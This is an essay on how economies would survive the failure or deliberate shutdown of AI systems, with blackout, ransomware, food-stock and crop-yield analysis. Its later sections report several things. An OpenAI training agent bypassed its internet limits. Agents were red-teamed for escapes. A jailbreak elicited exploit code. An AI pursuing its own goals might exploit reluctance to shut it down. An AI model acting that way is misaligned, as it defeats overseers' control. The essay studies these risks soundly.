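On 23 December 2015, in an attack that did not involve AI, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across a screen they could no longer control. The attackers then wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not have reclosed the breakers remotely even after regaining control of their screens.

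After a cyber attack cut power in Ukraine, technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the power companies worked without much of their automatic control for weeks or months. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes the attack and points out that countries more dependent on automation might find manual recovery harder.

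Technicians could take over after the attackers destroyed the remote link because the breakers also had hand levers, which the attackers could not destroy. The companies had enough technicians who knew the equipment, and people had run the grid manually within living memory. If the breakers had accepted only electronic commands, the technicians could have done little until replacement devices arrived.

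The rest of the country was also still working, including the power stations and the high-voltage grid, so the technicians only had to reconnect customers and did not need a black start. They were also reversing a simple action. If an AI that balanced thousands of batteries, solar panels and car chargers failed, the people taking over would have to make many new decisions every minute. Even if they could operate the breakers by hand, they would need to know which neighbourhood the grid could safely supply next.

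### Making aluminium from paper orders

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work by hand for much longer after ransomware spread through its computers on 19 March 2019. The company refused to pay and switched many of its plants to manual operation. According to its public updates, the smelters, which produce the metal, ran almost normally with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into parts was at about half of normal output after two days and 70–80% after a week, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill.

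Access to information probably explains much of the difference. A smelter repeats the same process day and night, so its workers can continue without knowing who will buy the metal. Workers at a parts plant need to know the exact shape, alloy and delivery date for each order. Plants with printed orders and instructions could continue from paper, but those whose records existed only on the locked computers lacked the information they needed, as Toyota's factories did.

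The recovery also shows that manual output can improve quickly. The equivalent of *f* in the flour formula rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 within a week as staff found records and worked out new routines. However, Norsk Hydro's suppliers, customers and banks still had working computers, and specialists from other companies came to help.

Press accounts give some of the credit to older employees who remembered running the plants from paper. Without such people, the staff could still learn from printed orders what each customer wanted, but not how to fit thousands of orders into a week's work.

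## How long could people live without the supplies, and how many might die?

Norsk Hydro's staff could still buy food while they learned to run their plants from paper. In a wider failure, people would have to live on stored supplies while they relearned how to produce and deliver goods by hand.

The flour formula, *B* / (*r* − *f*), gives a first estimate of how long the stocks would last. *B* is the stock in days of normal use, *r* is the share of normal use that people need, and *f* is the share of normal output that the fallback delivers. Suppose a country has 10 days' stock and people can manage on 70% of normal use. The stock lasts about 33 days if the fallback delivers 40% of normal output, and about 17 days if it delivers 10%. Improving the fallback helps most when it already nearly meets people's needs. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds about three days, while raising it from 50% to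 60% adds 50 days.

The formula gives the date when the stock runs out, but people can survive for some time after that. A healthy adult can live a few days without water and usually a month or more without food. The formula also assumes that everyone shares. If half the households have 20 days' food and the other half have none, the average is 10 days, but the households with none go hungry on the first evening.

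### Food, water, fuel and insulin

For food, *B* covers everything from farm silos to kitchen cupboards. Aid agencies plan on about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. Rich countries supply about 3,500, including what people throw away, so *r* is about 0.6. The fallback is whatever farms, mills and lorries can still deliver. Germany's government also stores about 800,000 tonnes of food for emergencies, mostly grain. This reserve has enough calories to feed the country for about two weeks, but only if people could mill the grain, bake the bread and deliver it.

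People can cut their use of water much further. The average German uses about 125 litres a day at home, while aid agencies plan on about 15 litres for drinking, cooking and basic washing, which makes *r* about 0.12. At that rate, a tank that normally lasts six hours would last two days. But a water company can't easily make people use so little while the taps still run. Many would fill their baths at the first warning, which would push *r* above 1 and empty the tank in less than six hours.

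Making fuel stocks last would be easier than getting the fuel from depots to places that need it, such as hospitals. Members of the International Energy Agency, who include most rich countries, must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports. If a government reserved fuel for ambulances, food lorries and emergency generators, and these used a fifth of the normal amount, 90 days' stock would last 450 days.

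People with type 1 diabetes can hardly ration insulin because they need nearly the full dose every day. This means *r* is close to 1, and *f* is zero if no deliveries arrive, so ten days' supply lasts about ten days. Most insulin becomes unreliable after about a month without refrigeration, so even a large stock at home would not last through a long power cut.

### Two weeks without electricity

In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office published a study of a power cut that affects several federal states and lasts at least two weeks. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, in *What happens during a blackout*, estimate how long each service could continue:

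| Service | What keeps it going | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones and internet | Batteries and generators | Landlines fail at once, most of the rest within hours or days |
| Road traffic | Fuel already in vehicles | Falls sharply after 24 hours |
| Tap water | Storage tanks and emergency power | A few hours in most places |
| Livestock farms | Generator fuel | About 24 hours |
| Food shops | Goods on shelves and in warehouses | A few days |
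| Cash | Banks that stay open | A few days |
| Medical care | Hospital generators and medicine stocks | Less than a week |

Electric trains stop immediately when the power fails, and pigs and poultry in large sheds may die within hours without ventilation. Food warehouses hold plenty of stock, but much of it is frozen or chilled, and few warehouses can run on emergency power for more than two days. Water shortages then lead to blocked toilets, disease and fires that firefighters can't put out. Some taps keep working where water flows downhill from the source. Germany also has 5,200 emergency wells, or about one for every 16,000 people.

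Hospitals hold out longer than most other medical services, so nursing homes and dialysis centres send their patients there when their own power fails. The extra patients could overwhelm the staff as insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid run short. Petermann and colleagues expect a disaster by the end of the first week unless supplies and staff arrive from outside. They expect it would leave very large numbers of people dead or in worse health, but they do not estimate how many would die.

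Petermann and colleagues think that the fuel reserves that German law requires could cover the need even in a long blackout, and that workers could fill tankers by gravity, because most of the storage tanks stand above ground. But with the telephones down, dispatchers would struggle to find out which hospital was about to run out. In an AI-run economy, the system that failed might be the one that dispatches the fuel.

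The study describes a power cut, so it applies to an AI failure only if the grid goes down too. If only the food industry's AI failed, pumps, freezers and telephones would still work, and people would have much longer to organise deliveries by hand.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely at 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025. Voltage rose quickly and generators in Spain disconnected one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The investigators listed many interacting technical causes, and AI was not one of them. Trains, traffic lights, cash machines, telephones and internet connections failed across the peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025).

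About half an hour later, Portuguese officials learned that repairs might take up to 24 hours, according to *When the lights went out*, a paper on Portugal's health service. By 10:55 that evening, engineers had restored 55% of Spain's supply, according to *Blackout in Spain*. Power was fully back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, pv Europe reports.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths. Its main estimate compares total deaths with the number predicted from temperature, holidays and past trends. Over the two days after the blackout, Spain had an estimated 167 more deaths than expected (plausible range 28 to 300), particularly among women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear excess. Spain's monitoring system gave a similar estimate of 147 over three days, but its range includes zero.

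If the figure of 167 deaths is right, the blackout killed about three in every million people in Spain. That rate is a poor guide to a two-week blackout, because power returned before most stocks ran out. Deaths would probably rise slowly while tanks, batteries and hospital stores lasted, and much faster afterwards.

### Panic buying and cooperation

In autumn 2026, many Americans began to stock up for a disaster. A rumour spread on social media that the country would lose power for 90 days from 17 November. Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages* reports that people had misread a Pentagon order on military readiness, and that fact-checkers found the claim false. In the four weeks to 1 November, shoppers bought 154% more water-disinfecting tablets and 72% more disinfecting wipes than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech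 outages cause jitters*. ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions* reports that Costco's website had sold out of 21 of its 26 more expensive generators by 15 November.

Sales had already risen when a cluster of computer failures began on 12 November, so the rumour better explains how the buying started. The failures, to which Mathis (2026) connects the buying in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, probably prolonged it. The effect on the shops as a whole was small. In The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia*, an analyst calls it a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of product.

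A larger wave of buying could empty shops even if nothing had failed. Suppose a shop has three days' stock and customers start to buy twice as much as usual (*r* = 2). With normal deliveries (*f* = 1), the shop would run out in three days. If deliveries also fell by half, it would run out in two.

Whether stocking up does harm depends mainly on when people do it. If someone buys extra rice while deliveries are normal, the shop orders more, so the country's total stock rises. After deliveries stop, the same purchase only moves rice from a shop, where any customer could buy it, to one family's cupboard.

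Petermann and colleagues largely doubt the common expectation that people would panic and behave antisocially. They expect some people to become more aggressive and others more helpful, and they note that researchers know little about how people behave in long emergencies.

Sociologists have studied shorter disruptions since the mid-twentieth century. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, found that panic is rare and that survivors usually help one another before rescue services arrive. But looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops during New York's blackout of July 1977. A blackout of similar length in August 2003 brought little disorder to the city.

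Most of these emergencies ended within days, and people expected help, so famines may be a better guide to a long outage. In a 1980 review of famine accounts, the anthropologist Robert Dirks found that people often share more when food first runs short, then increasingly keep it for their close family as hunger grows. People would therefore probably cooperate a good deal in the first weeks of an outage, but less after months without enough food.

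### When outsiders can help

Puerto Rico lost its entire power grid to Hurricane Maria in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died by the following February, including those the storm itself killed. That was about 0.09% of the island's roughly 3.3 million people, a terrible toll but far from a collapse of the population. Ships and planes brought food, fuel and generators from outside, and many residents left for the mainland.

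Spain and Portugal also had help, because the blackout barely affected the rest of Europe and operators used power from France and Morocco to restart parts of the Spanish grid. The German study likewise assumes that undamaged regions can send supplies, although it says they probably could not send enough.

In a regional failure, *f* includes whatever outsiders deliver, and it can rise within days. In a global failure, no such deliveries arrive. An AI failure might fall between the two, because it could affect everyone who uses the same supplier, wherever they are. If every user of one company's model lost service, a neighbouring country that relied on the same model could do little to help, but a distant country that used a different model, or none, might still have food and staff to send.

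### Farming without industry

David Denkenberger, who wrote the 2018 classification of AI catastrophes with Turchin, co-founded ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people if industry stops worldwide. In a 2016 paper, he and several colleagues argued that it would still be technically possible to feed everyone if people ate the crops that now go to animals and biofuel, wasted less food and farmed more land. This is only weakly reassuring, because the plan also needs countries to cooperate and farmers to change their methods quickly.

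Early estimates were that crop yields would fall by about 60%, to roughly pre-industrial levels. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) replaced this single figure with a statistical model in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They compared yields on farmland around the world to estimate how much yields depend on fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then modelled a global loss of electricity by removing these inputs in two phases.

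In phase 1, the first year, powered irrigation pumps stop, and farmers have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide. Tractors keep running, because the world stores about 147 million tonnes of diesel and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep cattle that can pull ploughs. In phase 2, the diesel, fertiliser and pesticide have run out, and the only added nitrogen comes from the working cattle's manure.

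| Crop | Yield lost in phase 1 | Yield lost in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

These four crops provide 57% of the calories that people eat. Soybeans do fairly well in phase 1 because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall sharply once the machines stop. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In phase 2, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by about 44% in Europe and South America, with losses of up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa's average loss over the two phases is only about 26%, though its yields are lower to begin with.

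Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger than their model estimates. They had no suitable global data on seeds or farmers' knowledge of older methods. Most corn grows from hybrid seed produced by specialist companies, and the traditional varieties that cope better without fertiliser might be too scarce to plant everywhere. The model also implies that rice grows better without pesticide, which suggests that some of its estimated effects come from local conditions rather than from the supplies themselves. A farm that has never had fertiliser differs in many ways from one that has just lost it.

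World food reserves usually last four to seven months. If people need 70% of normal supply and farms produce 52%, the phase 2 level for wheat and corn, the reserves would last roughly two to three years by the formula. That is long enough to grow several more harvests, but only if countries share their food. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that governments might ban exports for fear that others will, which could leave people hungry even when there is enough food in total. Trade modelling suggests that most countries would lose a quarter to a half of their food imports in this scenario.

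All of these figures assume severe damage to power grids, which would be slow to repair because a large transformer, for example, takes 12 to 24 months to make. An AI failure would leave transformers, tractors and fertiliser factories intact, so harvests would fall this far only if people still could not run the equipment a year or more later.

### Would 90% of Americans die?

Some campaigners for a stronger power grid claim that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing electricity. The figure became prominent after a congressional hearing in July 2008 on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the manuscript of *One Second After*, a novel by William Forstchen in which 90% of the population is dead a year after an electromagnetic pulse attack, and asked whether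 this was realistic.

William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study the threat, answered that the figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy. Later witnesses and writers attributed the 90% estimate to the commission. Its 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people might die but did not calculate a death rate.

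Graham's comparison has some merit. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, and most lived in the countryside and knew how to farm with animals. Few Americans today have the skills, horses or tools to do the same. But the land could have fed more people than lived there in 1860. The population was growing fast, the country exported food, and farmers had yet to plough much of the Great Plains.

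The crop model is also evidence against the claim. American farmers harvest about 380 million tonnes of corn in a typical year, mainly for animal feed, fuel and export. If the harvest fell by 48%, the rest would still contain more than two and a half times the calories that 340 million people need. Even after a 75% loss, it would contain about a third more than they need. Corn alone would be a poor diet, and most of it would be in the Midwest, far from the big coastal cities. Deaths on the scale of the novel would therefore have to come mainly from a failure to plant, harvest and move food, or from disease and violence.

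Other critics dispute the premise of a year without power. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could cause a regional blackout but was unlikely to bring down the grid nationwide. That finding makes a year-long blackout less likely, but it does not help estimate how many people would die in one.

The siege of Leningrad, from September 1941 to January 1944, is one of the closest real cases to a large modern city going without supplies. For much of the first winter, the city had almost no electricity, heating or running water, and many residents received 125 grams of bread a day. Between 600,000 and a million of the city's about 2.5 million inhabitants died, most of them from hunger. More would have died if lorries had not crossed the frozen Lake Ladoga to bring in food and evacuate people.

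No one has made a comparable estimate for an AI failure. Leningrad's losses suggest that if very little food reached American cities for a year, tens of millions of people could die. The toll could reach 90% only if people also went twelve months without restoring much transport or moving closer to the food, even though an AI failure would have left the roads and lorries undamaged.

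## What if the AI is switched off or withdrawn on purpose?

A government or a supplier can also cause an outage deliberately. The more an economy relies on an AI system, the more harm stopping it would do, so people may leave a dangerous system running (the *shutdown dilemma*).

### Comparing the two harms

Suppose officials suspect that the AI planning a country's food deliveries is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that it causes a disaster if it keeps running, *L* the number of people who would die in that disaster, and *C* the number who would die because of a shutdown. If officials want to minimise expected deaths, they should stop the system when

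*p* × *L* > *C*,

which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

The flour formula gives a rough value for *C*. In the earlier example, a country has 10 days' stock and can manage on 70% of normal use. Suppose that once the stock runs out, 1,000 people die each day until a replacement system is working, and that the disaster that officials fear would kill 100,000. The table gives the probability of disaster above which a shutdown would save lives on balance.

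| Output of the manual fallback | How long the stock lasts | Threshold if a replacement takes 30 days | Threshold if it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of normal | 100 days | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 33 days | 0% | 57% |
| 30% | 25 days | 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 17 days | 13% | 73% |

Officials could switch the AI off on a slight suspicion if the fallback were 60%, because the stock would outlast the shutdown. With a 10% fallback and a 90-day wait, they would need to believe that disaster was about 73% likely, and few warnings are that certain. The model's assumption of a fixed number of deaths per day is crude, since hunger kills slowly at first, but the threshold would also rise as the fallback shrinks in a better model.

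Dependence also raises *L*, because a dangerous system can do more damage if it controls more deliveries. If *L* and *C* both doubled, the threshold would not change. Officials therefore lose the option of a shutdown mainly when people lose their fallback, and AI can spread without that happening.

Officials may also compare the harms over too short a period. A shutdown causes deaths once, but the risk of disaster recurs every year that the system runs. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% a year and a shutdown would kill 13,300 people, as in the table's last row with a 30-day wait. Over a minister's four years in office, leaving the system on would cause about 7,800 expected deaths, so a shutdown looks worse. Over 20 years, it would cause about 33,000, so a shutdown looks better unless engineers can make the system safe in the meantime. A minister who leaves the decision to a successor may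 also leave a smaller fallback, which would raise *C*.

### Orders from governments

The US government forced the withdrawal of leading AI models in June 2026, when stopping them still caused little disruption. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, a rule that limits which foreigners may use a technology. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans.

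Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In terms of the comparison, the company was arguing both that *p* was low and that *C* was high.

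The number of users is a poor guide to *C*, though. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and left its others running, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Some lost money for a time. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had subscribed or upgraded around the launch, but that some Americans were still waiting for the money. Customers in the EU had more success getting refunds, because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel.

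Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic had added a filter to the restored service that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software would have needed to test that software again.

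The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. If a similar order came after mills and hauliers had spent ten years building their work around one model, an 18-day suspension would last longer than the 17 days of food in the table's last row.

Governments act more slowly against technology that people already depend on. In July 2020, Britain decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G mobile networks for security reasons, but gave operators until the end of 2027. The head of BT, the largest operator, had said the company needed at least five years, and ideally seven, to avoid disrupting service. Ministers accepted the security risk for longer because removing the equipment quickly could have cut off people's phones.

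Sanctions can interrupt a service even in a country that did not impose them. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and arranged email with an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Nayara lost office tools but kept control of its refinery. It supplies thousands of filling stations, and if an AI service had been scheduling its tankers, a similar cutoff could have stopped fuel deliveries.

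### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

Suppliers also stop their own systems. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. An AI that ran a mill would need both inference, which means running a trained model, and tool use, which means letting the model act through other programs.

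The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it had resumed "internal inference", so the pause probably affected OpenAI's own researchers rather than its customers. The researchers could presumably still use less capable models. OpenAI could therefore delay its experiments without interrupting anyone's food supply.

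The pause also gave engineers time to look for other faults, a benefit that the comparison of harms leaves out. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. A government deciding whether to stop a system should count what it might learn while the system is off.

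Stopping the original training run took longer than OpenAI had planned. In August, the company had announced that staff must pause a run if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Operators would probably hesitate longer if stopping a system also stopped a city's food deliveries.

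### The Cursor cutoff that never happened

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives a proposed date of 12 November, 76 days later, which was the most notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It also said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, its most advanced.

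Developers who used Cursor had several alternatives. SpaceX's own Grok 4.5 was already available to every subscriber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). They could also keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they opened accounts directly with OpenAI, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

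In the end they needed neither, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and also made Astra available there. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, but it does not report what either side pays.

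### Who gains bargaining power

OpenAI's reversal may be an example of dependence weakening a supplier's resolve. In August, the company gave safety as one reason for the cutoff, saying it felt newly responsible for how customers used Astra. Three months later, it agreed to supply Astra to the same owner. The new protections may have resolved its concerns, but it has not published them in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

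Money may also have mattered. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had paid so much for. Nobody has confirmed either guess. If they are right, each company depended on the other, which made the cutoff expensive for both. A bakery that buys a tiny share of a supplier's output would not have this protection, because the supplier would lose little by cutting it off.

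A government can also put pressure on an AI company by threatening to stop buying from it. VTC News reports that Anthropic is suing the US government for labelling it a "supply chain risk", which can shut a company out of defence contracts. The government reportedly applied the label in retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to provide AI for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The government could threaten to take its business elsewhere only because it could manage without Anthropic's models. An army that depended on them would have to accept the company's conditions or force it to cooperate.

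Dependence on AI can also weaken oversight. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe AI through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. But a regulator may not use that power if a shutdown would empty the shops, and a supplier that knows this can take less care. An AI system pursuing its own goals could also benefit from this reluctance, as in Christiano's takeover scenario.

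### How quickly customers can switch

The opposing view is that competition prevents most of this harm, because customers can move to another supplier or use an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The withdrawals of 2026 mostly support this view, since Fable 5's users still had other Claude models and Cursor's users still had Grok. But most of those customers were asking questions or writing code, and could switch by choosing another model from a menu.

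A ban in Italy let economists measure how quickly such users adapt. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, so some programmers probably kept using ChatGPT instead of replacing it. Programmers had also had only a few months to come to rely on it.

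Systems that run a business take much longer to replace. A bakery would have to connect a new ordering system to its tills and its mill, give it past sales records, and check its orders against real demand before trusting it. If the old supplier held the records, the bakery might have to start without them. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system after more than two years of preparation. Up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, and the bank took about eight months to return to normal.

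The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023, normally allows 30 days for a customer to move between cloud services, and up to seven months where 30 days is technically unfeasible. The old service keeps running during the move, but a sudden withdrawal would cut it off, so a business that needed seven months to switch would have to rely on its fallback for that long. In the invented food example, even a 90-day wait made most shutdowns very costly.

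Switching suppliers also gets harder when everyone does it at once. Suppose four suppliers have equal shares of the market and one withdraws. The other three would each have to serve a third more customers. If they had only 10% spare capacity, they could meet about 83% of the original demand until new data centres were built, which takes years. Many of the leading AI companies are also American, so one government could order several of them to stop on the same day, and having rival suppliers would then give little protection.

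Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because a supplier cannot remotely switch off a copy that a bakery runs on its own computers. The bakery still needs suitable chips and someone who can maintain the model, and it must have both in place before it loses its main system. But a government that discovered a serious danger in the model could not remotely switch off these copies either, and would have to persuade or force every bakery to stop using its own.

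## What would keep a failure survivable, and who would pay for it?

A bakery that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to worry about a supplier withdrawing it, but a power cut or a flaw in the model could still stop production. Most protective measures likewise guard against only some causes or effects of a failure. They are still worth combining, because an outage becomes a catastrophe only if it hits many basic goods at once, people have no adequate fallback, and it lasts longer than the stocks. A country could therefore avoid the catastrophe by reliably preventing any one of these conditions.

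### Stopping systems from failing together

As the beta-factor calculation showed, a second supplier helps a bakery only if the two suppliers' systems fail for different reasons. A city can get some of this protection more cheaply if its bakeries choose different suppliers. If half use one AI and half use another, the city keeps about half its bread when one AI fails, without any bakery paying for a spare. But some bakeries have to use the second-best product, and nobody has the job of persuading them. Variety seems to have helped in the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when Apple and Linux computers kept running.

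Staged updates limit the damage from a bad change. The supplier first sends an update to a small share of customers, watches for trouble, and then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases for the type of file that caused the crashes. The main drawback is delay, which is dangerous when an update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. A short trial may also miss wrong output. For example, a trial in June will not reveal that a new model orders too little flour in cold weather.

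A model that runs on site can keep working when the internet or the supplier's data centre fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask vendors whether their AI can work this way. In July 2026, the two agencies and their partners published more guidance on isolating vital control systems during an attack or crisis (CISA, 2026). The first step is to find the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Australia's target is for operators to run essential services for three months with no outside connection, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

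The agencies wrote this advice to counter hostile states, but a waterworks that could meet the target would also survive a long cloud outage. It would have to buy its own computers and employ people who can maintain the model. A small forecasting model can run on an ordinary computer, but a large language model needs expensive chips. An isolated model also stops receiving updates, so its accuracy may fall as conditions change. If every waterworks runs a copy of the same model, isolation doesn't protect them from a flaw in it.

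### Keeping a second way to do the work

Hand controls are the simplest fallback. A valve with a handle costs little more than one without, but adding handles to thousands of valves already underground would be very expensive. The best evidence that hand controls work comes from Ukraine, where workers used them to restore power quickly after the 2015 cyberattack.

For work that is too fast for people, engineers can install a simple backup controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to do this in a 2001 paper. Engineers work out the conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the system back to safety. A monitor checks the system continually and hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves those conditions.

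An AI running a water tower, for example, might let the level fall overnight and refill the tank when electricity is cheap. The simple controller would just run the pumps whenever the tank was less than half full. The monitor would switch to the simple controller while there was still time to refill the tank before people got up. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls use rules from the older, well-tested 747.

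This design requires engineers to build and test two controllers, and keeping the AI away from the limits gives up some of the savings it could make. It also works better for controlling water levels than for planning. A shop can fall back on last month's average sales, but no equally simple rule can route a thousand lorries through a city. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems and plan how to bypass or replace an AI that fails.

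Trained people can do some of the planning that simple controllers can't, if they practise. CISA recommends exercises and drills as well as written plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Operators should also look for repairs that depend on a licensing server, a computer that confirms the customer has paid for the software. A mill could have the right spare controller but be unable to start it because the licensing server was offline.

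Suppose a bakery turns off its AI and plans by hand for one week every quarter. If hand planning lowers output by 10%, the drills cost about 0.8% of a year's output, plus the wages of any planners the bakery would not otherwise employ. Facebook's drills helped its engineers bring services back in 2021 without a dangerous surge in power use. Airlines have run drills for longer, but pilots mostly practise flying one plane. A few weeks of practice a year may not prepare a wholesaler's staff to plan thousands of deliveries.

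### Lasting through a long outage

The main expense of a restart plan that needs no AI is staff time. Engineers list what each system needs to start, look for circular dependencies, and print the instructions. A grid operator might find that its plan for restoring power relies on an AI to choose which neighbourhood to reconnect next. It could then write down a fixed order with the waterworks and hospitals near the top. Restoring power in a fixed order would be slower than with a good AI, but crews could follow the order by radio.

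Growing food without industry would be a last resort, but governments could prepare for it. They could store seeds of crop varieties that need little fertiliser, keep designs and instructions for hand tools and animal-drawn equipment, and test whether farmers can follow them. The cost could be small by government standards. In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues analysed about $30 million of spending on preparations for a worldwide loss of industry and found it very cost-effective. Their result is weak evidence, though, because it relied partly on a poll of people at a conference.

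Cuba lost most of its imported fuel and fertiliser in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Farmers replaced tractors with oxen, and people grew vegetables in the cities. Average food intake still fell by about a third, to fewer than 1,900 kilocalories a day in 1993, and an illness linked to poor nutrition damaged the nerves or eyesight of about 50,000 people. Cuba avoided mass starvation, but it had a working government that rationed food, and it could still import some.

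### Finland's stockpiles

Stocks are the most direct protection against a long outage, and Finland has unusually large ones. The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026) reports that Finland kept its food reserves after the Cold War while most countries dismantled theirs. Sweden and Norway are now rebuilding their reserves. Finland increased its grain reserve from six months of normal consumption to nine in 2023, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). Finnish companies and the state together also hold at least five months' fuel, the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) reports.

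By the flour formula, a nine-month grain reserve would last 15 months if people ate 70% of their usual amount and the fallback delivered 10% of normal output. But the nine months is based on how much grain people eat when they also have meat, milk and vegetables. If those ran out and people ate twice as much grain as usual, with no new grain arriving, the reserve would last four and a half months.

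The cost is modest. Stockpiling cost Finland €40.0 million in 2025, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. With a population of 5.6 million, that is about €7 per person, or €4.53 without capital costs. However, the fund that pays for the stocks has assets of about €2 billion, or €350 per person, mostly the stocks themselves. If that money could earn 3% a year elsewhere, Finland gives up as much as €60 million a year by keeping it in grain and oil.

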